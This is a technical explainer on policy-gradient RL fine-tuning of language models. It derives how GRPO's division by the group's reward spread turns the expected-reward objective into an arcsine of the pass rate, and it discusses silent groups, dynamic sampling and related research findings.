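# What policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models optimises, compared with its written objective

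## The written objective and the update meant to follow it

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after it has learned to predict text and, in most cases, to follow instructions. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a separate scorer grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Developers use RL fine-tuning to fit chat assistants to people's preferences and to train reasoning models that work through mathematics and programming problems.

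Papers that present an RL method usually open with a formula for the quantity that training is meant to maximise. The training program uses a stand-in for that formula that software can differentiate. People have added rescalings, limits and averages to the stand-in for stability or convenience. Some of these additions leave the average update pointing along the formula's gradient, and others change what the model learns. We can tell them apart with a little algebra, starting from the formula.

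### One round of training

A round begins with a prompt $x$, such as a problem from a mathematics competition. The model writes a response $y$ one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. RL researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters.

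Each response then receives a reward $R(x,y)$, a single number. For matters of taste, the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to imitate human judgement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to train one. The language model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, human labellers pick the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. When a question has a definite answer, an automatic checker can assign the reward instead. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple checker that gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

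Many runs also keep a frozen copy of the model from before RL began, called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The program uses this copy only to compute the probability of responses that the current policy wrote, which gives a measure of how far training has moved the model.

### The written objective and its optimum

The formula at the head of most papers is expected reward minus a charge for drifting from the reference:

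$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one prompt, it equals the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current policy puts probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference. With the current policy as the first argument, as here, it is called reverse KL, and swapping the arguments gives a different penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

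Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for using the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy will start producing text unlike that data. The penalty also keeps the policy's answers varied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the second point more strongly in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without the penalty, the best possible policy gives all its probability to the response with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

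With the penalty, the best policy has a closed form. Take one prompt and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[R-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ add up to one, and it does not depend on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the objective is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. This optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and then normalised. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof for agents that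 act over many steps.

Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the reference policy answers a problem correctly a quarter of the time, which is odds of 1 to 3. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum multiplies those odds by $e^{2}\approx 7.4$, and the pass rate (the probability of a correct answer) rises to 71%. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$ and the pass rate exceeds 99.9%. In both cases, any two correct responses keep the odds relative to each other that they had under the reference policy, because the optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The written objective therefore doesn't favour short correct answers over long ones, or one style of correct solution over another.

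Many reasoning runs set $\beta$ to zero. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy drifts, so the penalty loses its main purpose, and dropping it frees the memory and computation that the reference policy needs. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on training models to use tools in mathematics, also omits the penalty. Without it, the optimum is no longer unique. Korbak's collapse onto a single response happens only when one response has the highest reward. A 1-or-0 checker gives thousands of correct responses the same top reward, so every policy that always answers correctly is equally good. Which of these policies a run heads towards depends on where it starts and on its updates.

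### From the objective to a gradient

Training moves the parameters a small step at a time in the direction that raises $J$, so it needs the gradient of $J$. Leave the penalty aside for a moment and take one prompt. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to list, but one identity from calculus, $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, turns its gradient into an average that sampling can estimate:

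$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which statisticians call the score, is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The method is to sample responses, multiply each one's score by its reward, and average the results. RL textbooks call this REINFORCE, after a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and the whole response's reward multiplies each of them.

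The KL penalty adds a wrinkle, because $\theta$ now appears twice: in the distribution that produces the samples and inside the quantity to average. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the general rule for this case. The gradient has two parts, the quantity times the score and the direct derivative of the quantity. For reverse KL the direct derivative is $-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and the score averages to zero, as the next derivation shows. What remains is

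$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues report that the standard approach applies the penalty by subtracting the log-ratio from the reward model's score, then gives the result to the RL algorithm as the reward.

This estimate is very noisy. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists high variance as the well-known weakness of REINFORCE. To see where some of the noise comes from, add 100 to every reward. The preferences have not changed and neither has the expected gradient, but now every sampled response, good or bad, gets an enormous push upward, and the useful difference between 100 and 101 emerges only after a great many samples. The cure is to subtract a baseline $b$, some estimate of the reward that the prompt yields on average. As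 long as $b$ does not depend on the response, it contributes nothing to the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so raising some means lowering others, and pushing equally on every response has no net effect. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline.

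One baseline that is easy to compute is the mean reward of a group of $G$ responses sampled for the same prompt. Strictly, this breaks the condition that the baseline be independent of the response, since each response's own reward enters the mean. The other $G-1$ rewards are independent of the response, so subtracting them doesn't change the expected gradient. Subtracting $1/G$ of the response's own reward shrinks the expected gradient by the factor $(G-1)/G$ but keeps its direction. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that multiplying the mean-centred advantage by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the "leave-one-out" advantage, which compares each response's reward with the mean of the others and is unbiased.

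### What the software differentiates

Deep-learning libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which records every arithmetic operation between the parameters and the loss, then applies the chain rule backwards through the record. Schulman and colleagues (2015) point out that this is enough only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters. This condition fails when training on expected reward, because the reward depends on randomly sampled tokens, which are discrete and can't change by small amounts. The training program receives the checker's 1 or 0 as a number with no recorded operations linking it to $\theta$, so the library can't compute a gradient from it.

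So programmers write something else, a surrogate loss, whose derivative happens to be the estimate they want:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Differentiating with the samples $y_i$ and their advantages $A_i$ held constant gives minus the average of advantage times score. The minus sign is there because optimisers minimise. Lambert's book implements this in three lines of code. The first sums the token log-probabilities of each response, the second multiplies these sums by the advantages and averages with a minus sign, and the third calls the backward pass.

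A common variant replaces the log-probability with a ratio, the response's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The two forms have the same gradient at the moment of sampling. Their values differ, but neither measures how well the model is doing. In the ratio form, every ratio starts at 1, so with mean-centred advantages the surrogate starts each update at exactly zero, whether the model solves most of its problems or hardly any. Training uses only the gradient, and the library will compute the gradient of whatever expression the programmer writes. Dividing a term by something that looks harmless therefore changes the gradient the model follows without producing an error message.

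### PPO and GRPO in full

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples, which the plain surrogate does not justify. For language models, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives the expression as

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\bar\rho_t A_t\big)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

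Here $\bar\rho_t$ is the ratio $\rho_t$ clipped to the range $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$, so a value outside the range is replaced by the nearest endpoint. The advantage $A_t$ varies from token to token because PPO trains another large network to predict the final reward from each partial response and uses its predictions as the baseline. The KL penalty does not appear in the expression because it is included in the reward for each token.

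*DeepSeekMath* then introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which discards the prediction network, roughly as large as the policy itself, and compares the responses in a group with one another:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,\dots,y_G\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Bigg[\sum_{i\le G}\;\sum_{t\le|y_i|}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\Bigg]$$

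$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},\qquad k_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}-1$$

The group advantage $A_i$ is the response's reward minus the group mean, as in the baseline above, but this difference is now divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the response has the same advantage. The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the response. Clipping again turns $\rho_{i,t}$ into $\bar\rho_{i,t}$. Together, the clip and the minimum remove a token's gradient once its ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1, upward if the advantage is positive or downward if it is negative.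 The $|y_i|$ in the denominator divides each response's total by its number of tokens, and the $G$ averages over the group. The term $k_{i,t}$ is a per-token estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy, which GRPO puts directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

These formulas contain two frozen policies, and in *Lecture 3* of his course, Lambert tells students not to confuse them. The old policy changes with every batch and is used only in the ratio, while the reference policy normally stays fixed for the whole run and is used only in the penalty.

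*DeepSeekMath* calls both expressions objectives, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* uses the same word for its version two years later. For the purposes of this report, they are surrogate losses with the sign flipped. An optimiser increases them one batch at a time, with samples and advantages held fixed, and the maximum value it reaches is not itself of interest. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 responses per question and $\beta=0.04$, which raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. That run made a single update per batch, so clipping had no effect, but the divisions by length and by the standard deviation and the KL term were all active.

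### A test for any update

A surrogate loss, however complicated, produces an update that is a sum over tokens of some number times the token's score. The test is to find that number, average the update over random samples to get the expected update, and compare the expected update with $\nabla_\theta J$.

*DeepSeekMath* carries out the opening step in an appendix, under the name "gradient coefficient". It assumes one update per batch, so that every ratio equals 1 and the clip drops out. With the averaging factors included, the multiplier on the score of token $t$ in response $i$ under GRPO is

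$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}-1\right)\right]$$

whereas an unbiased estimate of the written objective's gradient has

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[R_i-b-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\right]$$

The update differs from the written objective in three ways. It divides by the length, it divides by the standard deviation, and its drift term has a different form. Clipping adds a fourth difference when a run takes more than one step per batch.

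Averaging can reveal what a difference amounts to. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, do this for 1-or-0 rewards by looking for the function whose gradient the expected update is. Their simplest case is a popular shortcut in which the trainer samples answers, throws away the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest. Write $p$ for the pass rate. The average score among correct answers is $\nabla p/p$, which is the gradient of $\log p$. Expected reward is $p$ itself, with gradient $\nabla p$. So the shortcut climbs the logarithm of the pass rate, and a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries counts fifty times as heavily, relative to the plain gradient, as a problem it solves every second time. (The match is exact if the trainer keeps sampling until a set number of correct answers turns up, and close if the sample size is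 fixed.)

The first of three kinds of discrepancy affects only noise or step size. A valid baseline, for example, changes only the variance of the gradient estimates. Using the mean reward of a group of $G$ samples as the baseline also scales the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, but this factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates.

It may instead reweight prompts or responses, as the logarithm does. Davis and Recht see little problem with reweighting prompts. They note that if a policy is flexible enough to answer every question in the training set, any increasing function of the pass rate has the same optimum, which is to be right every time. They compare choosing among these functions to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification. They also concede that the practical effects are hard to predict when a run trains on many questions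 at once, as most real runs do. Those runs stop well short of perfect accuracy and use one set of parameters for every prompt, so the prompt weights affect which problems the model learns.

Alternatively, the discrepancy may move the optimum, so that even unlimited training would end at a different policy. Replacing reverse KL with another penalty can do this, and so can reweighting when $\beta$ is above zero. If an update multiplies the reward on some prompt by $c$ and leaves the penalty unchanged, the best policy for that prompt becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{cR/\beta}$, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $c$ for that prompt. The reassuring result from Davis and Recht applies to runs without a penalty.

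### One prompt, eight answers

A small example will serve for working out each of these effects in numbers. The policy answers one prompt eight times, and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two answers are right and six are wrong, so the mean reward is $2/8=0.25$. Subtracting it gives the plain centred advantages:

| Answers | Length of each | Reward | Reward minus mean |
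|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right | 200 tokens | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 right | 400 tokens | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 wrong | 200 tokens | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 wrong | 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.25 |

The two right answers have a total weight of 1.5, and the six wrong ones have a total weight of −1.5. If the update follows expected reward, it multiplies the score of every token in a right answer by 0.75 and the score of every token in a wrong answer by −0.25, apart from the common factor of one eighth. Each token in the wrong answers of 1,000 tokens gets the same multiplier as each token in the wrong answers of 200.

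## How dividing by the group's spread changes the objective

GRPO turns the eight rewards in the example into advantages by subtracting the group's mean, 0.25, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change what the average update optimises, but the division gives some prompts more weight than others, so the average update follows the gradient of a different function of the pass rate.

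A mean-centred advantage is the leave-one-out advantage times $(G-1)/G$ (see the first section). For a right answer in the example, one of the other seven answers is right, so the leave-one-out advantage is $1-1/7=6/7$, and multiplying by $7/8$ gives the 0.75 in the table. GRPO without dividing by the group's spread therefore uses the same advantage as leave-one-out REINFORCE, up to that constant. Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), does too, and it also drops the division by length.

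### The arcsine objective

With 1-or-0 rewards and $k$ right answers among $G$, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

In the example $\sigma=\sqrt{12}/8=0.433$. Each right answer's advantage rises from 0.75 to 1.73, and each wrong answer's goes from −0.25 to −0.58. (PyTorch's default standard deviation divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which gives 1.62 and −0.54. That is another constant factor.)

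Dividing by the spread multiplies all eight advantages by the same factor, 2.31, so this prompt's update keeps its direction but gets longer. Because the factor differs between prompts, the division changes their relative weight. A prompt with four right answers out of eight has $\sigma=0.5$, so its advantages are multiplied by 2, while one with a single right answer has $\sigma=0.33$ and a factor of 3.02.

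For large groups we can work out what this does on average. The group mean approaches the pass rate $p$, the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the expected update for one prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

The derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so by the chain rule GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, while the reward term of the written objective is the average of $p$. Davis and Recht derive this, as do Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Thrampoulidis et al. also note that statisticians have long used the arcsine of the square root to make the sampling error of an observed proportion roughly constant, since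 that error otherwise depends on the true proportion.

The arcsine curve has a slope of 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. GRPO therefore gives a small improvement on a very hard or very easy prompt more than twice the weight of the same improvement on a prompt the model passes half the time.

### A family of objectives

The large-group result is a special case of a formula that Davis and Recht give for groups of any size. Suppose a response's advantage depends only on its own reward and on $s$, the number of right answers among the other $G-1$. Call the advantage $b_s$ if the response is right and $a_s$ if it is wrong. For a fixed $s$, the part common to both cases acts as a baseline and averages to zero, which leaves $(b_s-a_s)\nabla p$. Averaging over $s$ gives an expected update of $h'(p)\nabla p$, with

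$$h'(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}$$

Every rule of this kind therefore performs gradient ascent on some function $h$ of the pass rate $p$. Plain REINFORCE gives $h=p$, fine-tuning on the right answers alone gives something close to $\log p$, and GRPO gives something close to the arcsine. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives nearly the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Conversely, for any smooth $h$, setting $b_s-a_s$ to the slope of $h$ at $s/(G-1)$ gives advantages that maximise a function that approaches $h$ as the group grows. GRPO code usually adds a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, and increasing that constant moves the objective back towards $p$.

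*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm. When an answer is simply right or wrong, $p$ is the likelihood that the model assigns to being right, and supervised learning normally maximises the logarithm of a likelihood. The logarithm has the expansion

$$\log p=-\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^j}{j}$$

where $(1-p)^j$ is the chance that $j$ attempts all fail. The $j=1$ term is $p-1$, so expected reward is the crudest approximation to the log-likelihood. Averaging the scores of the right answers among $N$ samples gives an unbiased gradient for the first $N$ terms. In code this is a one-line change to GRPO: divide the centred reward by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. (This version, which includes a baseline, follows the first $N-1$ terms.) In the example, the advantages become 3 and −1.

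The table below applies these formulas to four pass rates. Each entry is the weight on $\nabla p$ divided by the same rule's weight at $p=0.5$, because the learning rate can absorb the overall scale.

| Rule | p = 0.05 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division (expected reward) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1 | 1.33 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2.29 | 1.15 | 1 | 2.29 |
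| Maximum-likelihood RL, 8 samples | 3.04 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Exact log-likelihood | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |

GRPO favours both ends equally. The likelihood methods favour only the hard end, and more strongly.

The two GRPO rows differ in how much weight a prompt can get. With eight answers per prompt, the coefficients $b_s-a_s$ all lie between 1.77 and $\sqrt7\approx2.65$. The weight is an average of these coefficients, so no prompt can get more than 1.43 times the weight of an evenly split one. In the large-group limit, the weight has no upper bound. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces noise but also moves GRPO further from expected reward.

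If there is a KL penalty, the division also moves the optimum. For the prompt in the first section, which the reference policy answers correctly a quarter of the time, the written objective with $\beta=0.5$ is highest at a pass rate of 71%. If we replace $p$ with GRPO's $h(p)$ for groups of eight and keep the exact reverse-KL penalty, the maximum moves to about 98%. In the large-group limit it moves to 100%, because the slope of the arcsine grows faster than the penalty's near $p=1$. Someone who chose $\beta$ based on the written objective would therefore get a much weaker penalty than they intended.

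### What a single group contributes

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact expression for the update from one group, before any averaging. Let $\bar s_+$ be the mean score of the $k$ right answers and $\bar s_-$ the mean score of the $G-k$ wrong ones. With $\mu=k/G$, GRPO's advantages are $(1-\mu)/\sigma$ and $-\mu/\sigma$. Adding up,

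$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

because $\mu(1-\mu)=\sigma^2$. Without the division, the same sum comes to $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. Both updates push towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones, and only the coefficient differs. In the example it is 0.433 with the division and 0.1875 without.

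Even after the division, evenly split groups get the largest coefficient, because $\sigma$ is largest for them. The common claim that the division makes the model train hardest on prompts that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong is therefore mistaken. In a toy model where each prompt has one parameter of its own, the log-odds of a right answer, the contrast $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is always 1, so the size of the update equals the coefficient. For large groups, the undivided update is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 5%, a ratio of 5.3. GRPO's updates are 0.5 and 0.218, a ratio of 2.3 (about 3.9 with groups of eight). The extreme prompt still gets the smaller update under GRPO, but its share of the total is larger than in the true gradient.

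How much this matters depends on how many extreme prompts the training set contains. Bay and Yearick use Big-Math, which has 215,608 mathematics problems, each labelled with the share of 64 attempts that Llama-3.1-8B got right. They treat those shares as pass rates and use the one-parameter model. Dividing by the spread raises the share of the total gradient that comes from problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share from problems with pass rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

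These figures are for very large groups. Bay and Yearick also simulated training with groups of eight on 6,000 one-parameter prompts, with starting pass rates taken from Big-Math. In that simulation, the extreme prompts' share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had reached a mean pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Some of that lead may come simply from larger steps, since $\sigma$ is at most one half and dividing by it therefore at least doubles every step unless the learning rate compensates.

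### Silent groups

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every centred reward is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The chance of such a silent group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight this is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 10% at 25%, and 66% at 5%.

At very low pass rates, almost every group contains only wrong answers and so provides no learning signal. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, so 99.4% of groups of eight would be entirely wrong. The model would learn from about 40 of the 6,400 groups generated in a 200-step run. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups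 then provided a signal.

On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups are silent at $G=8$, 32% at $G=16$ and 17% at $G=64$. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gives 43% at $G=8$, which supports the formula. Llama solved 7.2% of the problems on all 64 attempts and 4.0% on none. The share of silent groups also grows during training, because the policy learns to solve more prompts consistently.

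A well-known response is the dynamic sampling in DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. As *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it, each iteration samples more prompts than it needs, discards those whose answers all have the same reward, and trains on the rest. The trainer still pays for generating the discarded answers. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), on training robot-control models, puts the expected cost of one useful group at

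$$\frac{G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

answers. At a pass rate of 10%, that is 1.76 times the nominal cost for groups of eight and 2.91 times for groups of four. *Prism-GRPO* avoids the expense by adding a continuous quality score to the reward, which makes exact ties practically impossible. The score changes the written objective too, of course. Another option is to remove very easy and very hard prompts from the training set at intervals, though the pass rates behind that choice go stale as the policy improves.

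*RAGEN-2* (2026), which filters out groups with low reward variance, notes that the gradient over the kept groups is in general a biased estimate of the gradient over all groups. The bias is harmless when the filter removes only silent groups and replaces them with groups from fresh prompts. Silent groups contribute zero gradient, so leaving them out of the average multiplies the expected update by the same constant for every prompt. A filter that also drops groups with a small but non-zero spread discards non-zero gradients, which changes the direction of the expected update.

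The update's direction also changes if the trainer keeps redrawing answers to the same prompt until the group contains both correct and incorrect ones. Redrawing multiplies each prompt's weight by $1/(1-p^G-(1-p)^G)$. For groups of $G = 8$, this factor is about 1 at a pass rate of $p = 50\%$ and about 3 at 5%. Bay and Yearick's simulation of DAPO, which redraws in this way, raised pass rates on the hardest prompts faster than either GRPO or the undivided update, but needed 3.5 times as many samples. If the loss includes a KL term, filtering out groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect also discards the KL gradient from those groups.

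### Bias in the groups that remain

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that in mixed groups, those with at least one right and one wrong answer, the mean reward overstates the pass rate of hard prompts and understates that of easy ones. This bias arises because mixed groups are selected by their results. A prompt with a 5% pass rate yields a mixed group of eight only when at least one answer is right, and the average pass rate in those groups is 14.9%. Yang and colleagues conclude that right answers to hard prompts get too little credit, so the policy learns too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones. They also show that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias, because the trainer computes the standard deviation from the same selected group.

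The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that hard prompts get too small an update. For the 5% prompt, the true advantage of a right answer is 0.95, and its average in mixed groups, without the division, is 0.83. That is 7/8 of the true value, the same harmless $(G-1)/G$ factor that comes from subtracting the group mean. The error is larger for wrong answers, whose average advantage is −0.145 when the true value is −0.05. Including the silent groups in the average explains both errors. About 70% of wrong answers to this prompt land in silent groups and get an advantage of zero, so the rest must get an advantage more negative than −0.05 to make up for them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unbiased over all groups. Their result matters most when a trainer resamples the answers to each prompt until they disagree, which makes the hard prompt's update too large.

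Their remedy nevertheless raised scores. It keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. On prompts where the model does worse than this estimate, it enlarges the advantages of right answers and shrinks those of wrong ones, and on easier prompts it does the reverse. Adding it to GRPO raised the average score over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6% to 52.5% for the 8B model. On MATH500, the gain was concentrated in the hardest problems, where scores rose by 3.4 points. These results suggest that reweighting prompts and answers can help, but they are weaker evidence that a bias was limiting GRPO, since the expected update had no such bias.

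### Whether hard prompts should count for more

Liu and colleagues first objected to the division, whose effect they call a question-level difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning has long normalised advantages, but usually over a whole batch, which scales every question equally. Normalising within each question gives questions different weights that nobody chose. Davis and Recht criticise the division less strongly, but they also see no reason to prefer any other function over the pass rate itself.

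A trainer may well want to favour hard prompts. Without the division, a prompt that the model solves one time in twenty has a very small gradient, and the run may end before the model learns it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* has the best evidence that giving hard prompts extra weight helps. It reports training Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 answers per problem. Its method, which divides by the mean instead of the spread, matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same chance of at least one right answer. In a smaller experiment, a 360-million-parameter model was trained on GSM8K for 50 epochs. GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE peaked after about 10 epochs, and the paper's method overtook them after about 30.

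This supports only GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts. GRPO gives the same extra weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right, where there is little left to learn, while the likelihood method reduces the weight of those prompts. The experiments change the weights on hard and easy prompts together, so they don't show which change made the difference. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse a simple way to keep the extra weight only on hard prompts, by multiplying GRPO's advantages by the group's failure rate. The weight on $\nabla p$ then becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which falls to zero as the model masters a prompt. They interpret the resulting objective as GRPO's arcsine plus a regulariser that leaves some probability on wrong answers, so that the model can still try other approaches.

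Favouring hard prompts risks rewarding lucky guesses. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, note that a single right answer among 16 gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$, compared with 1 for each right answer in an evenly split group, whether the model reasoned or guessed. Guessing on a four-option question gives four right answers in 16 on average. Lucky guesses are less likely on ordinary mathematics problems. In a training set of 7,399 problems from MATH, about a quarter have a whole-number answer between −10 and 10, and for those problems a random guess in that range is right about 5% of the time. Dividing by the mean instead of the spread rewards a lucky guess even more, because it gives a single right answer among 16 an advantage of 15.

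Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division on different grounds in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, arguing that it speeds up training. In gradient ascent, the safe step size is inversely proportional to the curvature of the function. For a simplified policy with one right answer per question, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's pass rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Prompts with pass rates near 0% or 100% therefore have low curvature and allow longer steps, and the division lengthens their steps. Under these assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than REINFORCE whenever the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The proof also requires that updates for different prompts do not interfere, which was roughly true at the start of their own training run but not by the end.

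Ge and colleagues also propose a method that takes the longer steps and keeps the written objective. It picks each prompt with probability proportional to $\sigma$, then applies the update divided by $\sigma$. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update is parallel to the gradient of expected reward. The trainer also rarely samples from prompts that would produce silent groups. The method requires a running estimate of the spread for every prompt in the training set.

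### What happens when trainers drop the division

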